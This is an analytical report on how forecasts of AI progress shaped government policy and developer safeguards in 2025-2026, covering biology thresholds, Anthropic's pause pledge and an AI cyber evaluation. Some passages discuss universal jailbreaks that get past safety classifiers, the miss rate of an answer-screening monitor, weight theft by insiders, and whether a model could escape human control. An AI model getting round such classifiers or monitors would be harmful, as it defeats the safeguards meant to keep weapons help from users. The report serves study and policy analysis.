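In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance for the New York Times. thezvi's *AI #117* reproduces the passages on AI. Vance said that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the podcast. He didn't name the author or the paper, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027, because Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo about it a few days earlier (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

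Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He also said the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, and he hoped Pope Leo would. He proposed no test, agency or talks with China.

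Parts of the interview suggest the forecast hadn't changed his general view. He expected relatively slow change and compared AI to the cash machine, which had left the country with more bank tellers than before. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* complained that he talked like an investor rather than a politician from Ohio. He worried more about teenagers befriending chatbots and about a world without cybersecurity, which he said could arrive "very soon".

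Readers disagreed about whether AI 2027 had failed. Asked about losing control of AI, Vice President Vance talked about beating China, as a critic of the scenario might have predicted. But American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for a decade, and Vance did not rule out a pause. thezvi found the answer more reasonable than expected and took it as an opening bargaining position, in which Vance might accept a pause if China paused too. That reading is generous, since Vance said "I don't know". This report classes the answer as an acknowledgement, which came about seven weeks after the forecast.

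Federal policy moved in other directions. That same week the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban in July. The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same month, did include preparation, such as government testing of the most capable models for national security risks. But President Trump had ordered the plan in January, before METR and the AI Futures Project published their forecasts, so the forecasts can't have prompted it.

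By 2026, officials' tone had changed. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model led people who had been almost contemptuous of AI safety a year earlier to reconsider. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that in September Vance voiced unease about some uses of AI, although the administration usually argues for deregulation. AI 2027's timeline had little to do with his complaint, which was partly about people treating AI as a person, something he had already worried about in 2025.

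### Where METR's measure was useful

Developers and assessors found METR's measure easier to use than AI 2027 because they could apply it to a particular model. OpenAI included METR's result in the safety document it published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, and the International AI Safety Report gives METR's figures to the governments that back it. All three are forms of preparation because they help people see how far capability has grown.

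GPT-5's time horizon served mainly as reassurance. METR judged that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research or by escaping human control, in part because its horizon was only about two hours. A horizon of several weeks would have undermined that argument. But OpenAI had not promised to hold back a model with any particular horizon, so it could consider the result in its decision without being bound by it.

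### DeepSeek R1 and the turn to competition

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests and that anyone could download. Reports that DeepSeek had trained it for less than $6 million alarmed investors. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model on which R1 was built, and left out research, staff and buying chips. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, which he said needed to focus on competing to win.

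Investors and politicians saw R1 as a break in the trend. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that month that it was close to what people should have expected. He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability had fallen to about a quarter of what it was a year before, and wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with that decline. Amodei was a competitor and wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to downplay R1. But his argument rests on a comparison that others could check, and few of the people who panicked had made such a comparison.

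Two weeks after the crash, Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, as Fortune (2025) reported. R1 gave supporters of deregulation a better argument, but they had begun deregulating before the markets reacted to the model. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day of R1's release and ordered his own action plan three days later, when the markets had still not reacted.

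DeepSeek's release in January led to some constraints on the company and on China. Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's app on 30 January, ten days after the release, because DeepSeek had not adequately explained what it did with personal data. Australia banned the app from government devices five days later. Both governments already had the legal powers they needed and a specific product to use them on. In the United States, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China cited DeepSeek when they called for limits on a chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. The administration imposed the limits in April and said in July that it would lift them. None of these measures made any developer test its models more carefully.

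The focus on competition continued in June, when Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, testified to the same committee. He welcomed the many headlines about an AI race with China as a sign that the country had at least partly woken up. He started with this race, which the members already knew about, and then broadened the discussion by telling them there were really two races.

### GPT-5 and the verdict on short timelines

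OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about a successor to GPT-4. Many users were disappointed, partly for reasons that had little to do with the limits of AI. On the first day, a fault in the system that chose between faster and more capable versions of the model made it look worse than it was, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had also withdrawn an older model that some people were fond of.

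Commentators quickly drew conclusions about the trend. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called GPT-5 overhyped and underwhelming. Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker whether AI might not get much better. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong.

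METR published its measurement of GPT-5 on 7 August, the day the model launched. OpenAI's previous best model, o3, had a time horizon of about an hour and a half when it came out in April. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would have reached about 2 hours 10 minutes by GPT-5's launch. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, which gave people who believed the trend no good reason to abandon it. A four-month doubling time would have produced a longer horizon, but the measurement couldn't rule that out because its uncertainty range ran from about one hour to four and a half. METR later revised its tasks and estimated GPT-5's horizon at about three and a half hours.

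David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made a stronger case two days after the launch. He argued that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong because they implied that one company would pull far ahead, whereas the leading models were bunched together and kept overtaking one another. He was right about the bunching, as the AI Futures Project's own grading later confirmed. The bunching is evidence against a monopoly on advanced AI, but it doesn't show when advanced AI will arrive, because companies that are close together can all be moving fast.

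R1 and GPT-5 were each a single data point close to the trend that forecasters had already projected. People took R1 as proof that AI was speeding up and GPT-5 as proof that it was stalling, because they compared the models with their expectations instead of with the data. In both cases, officials found support for the policy they already favoured. Commentators find it easier to write about a new model than about a trend, even when the trend contains more information.

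### Disagreement among forecasters

An official who wants to ignore AI 2027 can cite experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

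The panel's forecasts differ from AI 2027's partly because the two use different definitions. The panel's AGI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while AI 2027's dramatic year starts once AI can automate coding. Definitions can shift forecasts by decades. In a large survey cited by RAND, AI researchers predicted machines that outperform people at every task for 2047 and the full automation of labour for 2116, although the two sound similar.

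Experts have also tended to underestimate how well AI will perform on tests. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Institute said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. In an earlier exercise by Jacob Steinhardt, which RAND also describes, machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved after a year of underestimates, but superforecasters kept underestimating.

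AI 2027 forecast faster progress than has occurred, and someone who underestimated AI test scores could still be right that businesses will take decades to change how they work. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, since it hasn't happened. One review of 95 old predictions of human-level AI found that expert predictions looked much like amateur ones. RAND therefore has little confidence in particular dates but considerable confidence in the direction of change, because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project now score yearly forecasts, which should gradually show whose near-term forecasts are reliable.

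Disagreement alone is a weak reason for doing nothing. Suppose an official gives one chance in five to a group of forecasters who see a 50% probability of a serious danger by 2030, and four in five to a group who see 2%. The combined probability is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%

In the earlier cost-loss example, that probability is well above the 4% needed to justify a measure costing one unit and far above the 0.8% needed for a plan or a small testing team, but below the 20% needed for a constraint costing five units. An official can therefore think the alarmed forecasters are probably wrong and still have reason to make some preparations, though not yet to impose a ban. Waiting for forecasters to agree could also mean waiting until the outcome is known.

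The calculation is easy to abuse because anyone can raise the total by inventing a forecaster who makes a more frightening prediction. RAND warns that people can use catastrophic possibilities to defend almost any amount of precaution. The best available basis for weighting forecasters is their record of checkable predictions.

### What should wait for a demonstration

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers officials a way to act without deciding which forecasters are right. Language models did most of the drafting under human direction and review, so its arguments are a better basis for judging its advice than RAND's name. It recommends that security measures follow demonstrations and that labour policy wait for economic effects, but in both areas its advice requires officials to do more in advance than this suggests.

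A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Officials who intend to respond to demonstrated capabilities therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. They should also plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because starting a testing team too early does much less harm than starting it too late. The forecast is enough reason to hire testers, but restrictions should be based on the test results.

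Governments need to start setting up retraining or better unemployment insurance before they know who will lose work, because legislatures and agencies take years to do it. They can wait until they know before spending heavily on help. The US action plan made a start by creating a research hub to study AI's effects on work. A year later, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford said in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for those effects.

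RAND recommends concrete triggers that would make officials reconsider their assumptions, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks or automates more than half of AI research, but warns against tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. RAND infers that people can't specify thresholds well beforehand and will argue about what a milestone means once AI reaches it.

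That is partly true, but it may excuse the officials too easily. Few governments had said what they would do if AI passed the bar exam, and nobody has a duty to act on a milestone that has no plan attached. A trigger that leads only to a review is a reasonable compromise if somebody must hold the review and publish the result. The trigger also needs a test that works. RAND's example was a software project that lasts several weeks, far beyond the 16 hours above which METR distrusts its own measurements. An official who had adopted that example in early 2026 could not have relied on METR's chart by May to tell whether AI had reached it.

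## Biological weapons thresholds: developers acting before proof

In the spring and summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the biology information their newest models would provide, although there had been no attack and nobody had shown that the models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. RAND later advised that security measures follow demonstrations, but the two companies acted without one. Each new model had scored higher on biology tests than the last, and both companies had said in advance what they would do when a model came near a dangerous level.

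### From threat model to safeguard

An if-then commitment begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how an AI model could help them. Both companies concentrated on people with basic scientific training who want to make a known weapon. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company and outside biosecurity experts divided the weapon-making process into steps and looked for the critical ones, where failure would stop or greatly slow an attacker and where AI could do much of the work. They concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. A safeguard can therefore be useful if it catches people who keep asking, even if it doesn't block every dangerous fact.

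A model reaches the threshold in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches OpenAI's equivalent threshold, called High, if it could give novices meaningful help to create biological or chemical threats. Neither company says how much help is significant or meaningful.

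Researchers can't test such a threshold directly, because that would mean letting amateurs try to build a weapon. They use substitutes, such as questions about failed laboratory procedures, sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides what the results mean, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders and oversight from a committee of the board.

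Whether a developer adds safeguards before it is certain of the danger depends on whether its policy requires evidence of danger or evidence of safety. Suppose testers see a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. A company that adds safeguards only when it is 90% sure of the danger would do nothing, while one that omits them only when the chance of danger is below 5% would have to add them. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was closer to the second rule. Anthropic explained that it required the stronger safeguards both for a model that had reached the threshold and for one it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it.

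Anthropic called those safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. One part is meant to prevent misuse by customers. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic started preparing well before it had a model that might need ASL-3. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and in October 2024 it described the filters, monitoring and security controls it planned for that level. When it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, it judged the model to be safely below the threshold but saw some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It expected a later model to come near the threshold soon, and decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet shown they were necessary. These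 dated plans are good evidence that the trend in test results led to the safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, including tests of how to acquire a virus, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 and was still studying whether the model had crossed the threshold. It found that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, did not come near the threshold. The test results therefore affected how Anthropic judged each model, even though it had made its plan in advance.

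The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scanned customers' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Testers had already found a few that might work, and the company had ways to fix them.

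Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. For example, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Weights are large files, so this limit gives staff time to notice a theft. Copying a one-terabyte file at 10 megabytes a second would take more than a day.

### OpenAI's notice and ChatGPT agent

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected coming models to reach the High level. It said that waiting for a biological attack before choosing safeguards would not be acceptable. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on many of its models, including o3, which it still placed below High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the announcement alongside the precautions Anthropic had taken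 a month earlier.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent 29 days later. The system can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the new system did no better than earlier models, but all of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The new system answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5, but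 SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the newer system.

Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model without refusal training. They thought it would most help people with laboratory experience. It still got details wrong, and the experts judged that such errors could set a partly trained person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

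OpenAI also had people without a biology background take hour-long quizzes on making two biological agents, once with ChatGPT agent and once with only a search engine and similar resources. They averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. The study had too few participants to detect anything but a large effect. Participants used a nearly finished version of the product with its safeguards on, so the small difference might mean that the safeguards worked or that the model would have helped little even without them.

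OpenAI based the High designation on a trend. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp", and although each recent gain looked minor, it believed that several together could push a model past the threshold. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, points out that ChatGPT Agent scored much like o3 but that OpenAI's argument for releasing it was new. The company had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but now it relied on its safeguards.

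OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research with both good and bad uses. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second AI model decided whether each answer was safe to show. An OpenAI executive had told Axios in June that the company needed something like "near perfection". In a deliberately difficult test, the second model caught about 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless.

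A monitor that misses 16% of dangerous answers can still be effective against someone who needs many of them. If an attacker needed five such answers and each had an independent 16% chance of getting through, the chance of getting all five unnoticed would be 0.16⁵, or about one in 10,000. But a universal jailbreak that works once will probably work the next four times, so the chances are no longer independent. Both companies therefore prioritized universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed them before release.

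In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for choosing the High level without definitive evidence. The praise is deserved, but OpenAI gave up relatively little by making that choice. Neither company cancelled a model or kept it from the public, and most customers never ask about growing viruses. Both had promised to withhold any model they could not make safe enough, but the biology safeguards of 2025 did not test that promise.

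### The laboratory trial

While the companies were making these decisions, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues were measuring how much AI helped novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants came to the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

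The participants worked on five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models, which had their safety classifiers switched off, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They included the Claude Opus 4 series but apparently not ChatGPT agent, and participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks.

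Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

For more precision, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with a higher success rate than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, although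 even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped them.

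Specialists and superforecasters surveyed for the study had expected a much larger effect, predicting that 27% of participants would complete the core sequence with AI and 12% without it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, by contrast, forecasters had underestimated AI's scores in mathematics. People can evidently underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests while overestimating how much those gains will help an amateur in a laboratory.

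### Whether the precaution was premature

The trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 helped novices less than their test scores suggested, but it is only weak evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%, since the chance of a non-significant result is about 64% if AI doubles the odds and about 95% if it has no effect. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the probability should fall from 50% to about 22%. These figures use only the fact that the result was not significant. The slightly lower completion rate with AI is a little more evidence against a large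 effect, while the faster progress through the steps is evidence for one.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt to make a weapon in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the steps into a complete project, as an attacker would have to. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI and better tools. Four in ten participants in the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

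Anthropic and OpenAI didn't have these results in the summer of 2025. They had rising test scores, divided expert opinion and safeguards they could add at moderate cost. Under the cost-loss rule, a small chance of a catastrophic loss justifies a measure that costs little, even if the danger later proves smaller than feared. Starting early also gave the companies practice, which Anthropic cited as one of its reasons because it expected the first version of its protections to have faults. If the trial had come out before the launches, it would have been a reason to consider lighter safeguards, but not to go without them.

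The trial was published in February 2026, six months after its participants' last session, and by then the companies had replaced the models it tested. At the recent pace of progress, a study that takes eight weeks to run and half a year to publish will nearly always describe obsolete models. A company that insisted on such evidence before adding safeguards would therefore add them too late for the model that was tested.

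Waiting for proof would have failed in this case, but acting without it also has drawbacks. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in August 2025, again saying that it lacked definitive evidence. By June 2026, it was also treating GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% at predicting the results of real laboratory procedures and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, yet both have the same label. If every leading model is High, officials can't tell from the label whether the danger has grown. Biologists with legitimate questions also keep running into filters that nobody has shown to be necessary. Both companies offer exemptions to vetted researchers, which reduces the second problem but leaves the companies deciding who counts as legitimate.

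In 2025, Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Claude Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company instead plans to maintain or improve them. That is reasonable if newer models are more dangerous. But Anthropic could also have kept the protections because nobody wants to be responsible for switching off a biological weapons filter, and it isn't possible to tell from the company's record so far which explanation is right.

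### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first versions of Anthropic's policy made a much more demanding promise, to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with plans Anthropic would carry out regardless of what its competitors did and a separate list of stronger measures it recommended for the whole industry.

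Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three main reasons, one of which is that the test results were ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported the laboratory trial in the hope of better evidence and found the results ambiguous too. It had expected to have clear evidence at each threshold that it could use to persuade rivals and governments to act, but its own uncertainty gave it a weak case.

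Anthropic also blamed governments that were slow to act on safety and a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. This criticism fits the US federal government better than other governments. Anthropic partly concedes this in its policy, which cites the California and New York laws and the European Code as successes. But none of those measures would have made Anthropic's rivals pause alongside it.

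The remaining reason was that one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, companies can't currently stop the most capable states from stealing model weights and will probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would go against the spirit of the policy.

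In the rewritten policy, Anthropic also justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It withdrew a constraint partly because of a forecast about its competitors, so forecasts can evidently lead companies to relax limits as well as adopt them.

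The argument has force, since a pause by one company would do little about a rival's model. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody will pause. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to follow the stronger recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are too. It may never be that confident, because verification is difficult, as Mengesha and colleagues describe.

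In 2025 Anthropic treated uncertain test results as a reason to add safeguards, but in 2026 it gave them as a reason to drop its promise to pause. The responses differed because filtering biology questions only used some extra computing power and annoyed a few customers, whereas a pause could have made the company lose its place among the leading developers. Few managers would risk that over a danger their own tests couldn't confirm. A promise to pause therefore needs either a much clearer test or someone outside the company who can enforce it, and Anthropic had neither.

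### The charge that thresholds move

Critics say AI companies keep their safety limits only until those limits put them at a disadvantage. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a column in The Business Times, alleges that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then loosened them as competition increased. On the day Claude Opus 4 was released, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, made a similar accusation against Anthropic, which had been the first to publish a policy setting such thresholds.

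Anthropic's own list of changes offers some support for this. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the new scope may well have been more realistic for a company of its size. But employees are the people best placed to copy a model's weights, and the standard no longer required Anthropic to protect against the most skilled of them.

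An earlier change is more ambiguous, because Anthropic relaxed a deadline that it had missed. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible, and outsiders might never have known about the lapse if the company had not disclosed it.

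Anthropic also changed its biology thresholds. In March 2025 it added a level for more dangerous models, those that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying that the new wording matched the threat more closely. By July, that threshold required a model that could replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could create and use a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This is broader than the 2025 level because the team need not work for a state, but narrower because a model could greatly help such a team without replacing the specialist.

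The charge is weaker for the lower threshold, which covers helping novices with known weapons. Its wording changed slightly between May 2025 and July 2026, and it no longer mentions radiological and nuclear weapons. But Anthropic applied the safeguards before it was sure they were required, and kept them. OpenAI did the same with its High level. A company that only wanted to avoid its own limits could have used the ambiguous tests of 2025 as an excuse to do nothing.

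In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the February rewrite. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. He is right that the old policy allowed for such changes, and anyone who read it closely could have known that. But if a company can withdraw a promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, outsiders can learn little from the promise about what the company will do in an emergency, when they most need to know.

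Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Anthropic now publishes its safety goals and grades its progress towards them, and every three to six months it reports on the risks from its models, in some cases with outside review. These reports must describe any gap between what Anthropic does and what it recommends for the industry. The July policy already contains such a gap for models that could help create new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers protect these models well enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal them. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed against less capable attackers, to a wider range of uses.

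## Claude Mythos Preview: a cyber trend and then a demonstration

For cyberattacks, developers had a measured trend first and a demonstration a few months later, whereas for biological weapons they had rising test scores but never a clear demonstration. In late 2025 and early 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how fast AI was improving at cyber tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network. Both warnings concerned the same danger, so comparing what people did before and after April gives unusually good evidence of what each kind of warning achieves.

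### How AISI measured the trend

AISI's measure works like METR's time horizon, but it uses a success rate of 80% and its tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and used expert estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

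In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, or almost sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models against ten security professionals, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

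The estimates have weaknesses. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task to keep the results comparable, so its figures understate what a model can do with a higher limit. AISI says its curve is not a prediction, so an official who wanted a forecast had to extend the line and risk being wrong.

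### What people did before April 2026

AISI responded mainly by building harder tests. It had tracked cyber abilities since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and later with simulated networks that take a human expert many hours to attack. Anthropic had also worked with US government testers since about the middle of 2024. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for cyber risk as a precaution, the first time it had used that level for cyber risk, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The High level required safeguards before release, so OpenAI imposed a mild constraint on itself before anyone had demonstrated a complete attack.

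US federal policy was moving the other way. A security executive quoted by CPO Magazine contrasts the White House's March framework on state AI laws with the return to model testing a few months later.

These months are an imperfect test of how people respond to a trend alone. Officials already had a real incident to consider, because in November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed the cyberattack in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI agents. AISI's February estimate was also internal at first, so British ministers could have used it straight away, but a bank in New York could not.

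### What Mythos Preview did

Soon after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

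Whether a result looks like a trend or an event depends partly on how the testers score it. The improvement from 16 to 22 steps looks like continued progress, but the number of completed attacks rose from none to three. People outside the field mostly heard about the completed attacks. That emphasis is fair, since an attacker who stops halfway may gain nothing.

The model also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that it was roughly level with its competitors on easier exercises. It failed to finish a second simulation of an industrial site.

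Three successes in 10 attempts leave the true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. A later version of the model finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, which could be an improvement or luck. It also finished the industrial site in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. The simulations were easier than most real targets because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

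### Who responded, and how soon

Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

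Governments reacted within days, mostly by warning people and asking them to prepare.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Days after 7 April | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Withheld the model from the public and gave defenders access | 0 | Constraint and preparation |
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned the heads of the largest banks | 0 | Preparation |
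| 10 April | Bank of Canada | Met the country's major lenders | 3 | Preparation |
| 15 April | UK ministers | Wrote an open letter to business leaders | 8 | Acknowledgement and advice |
| 15 May | UK Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Issued a joint statement to financial firms | 38 | Preparation |
| 1 June | European Commission | Confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos | 55 | Preparation |
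| 2 June | US president | Signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity | 56 | Preparation |
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Required a licence to export Mythos and Fable models | 66 | Constraint |

The two zeros for 7 April are misleading. Before the public knew about the model, some partners had been using it for several weeks and Anthropic had been discussing its abilities with US officials. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell is confident that those discussions led to the bank meeting. The true lag was therefore probably days or weeks, but neither side has said when the discussions began.

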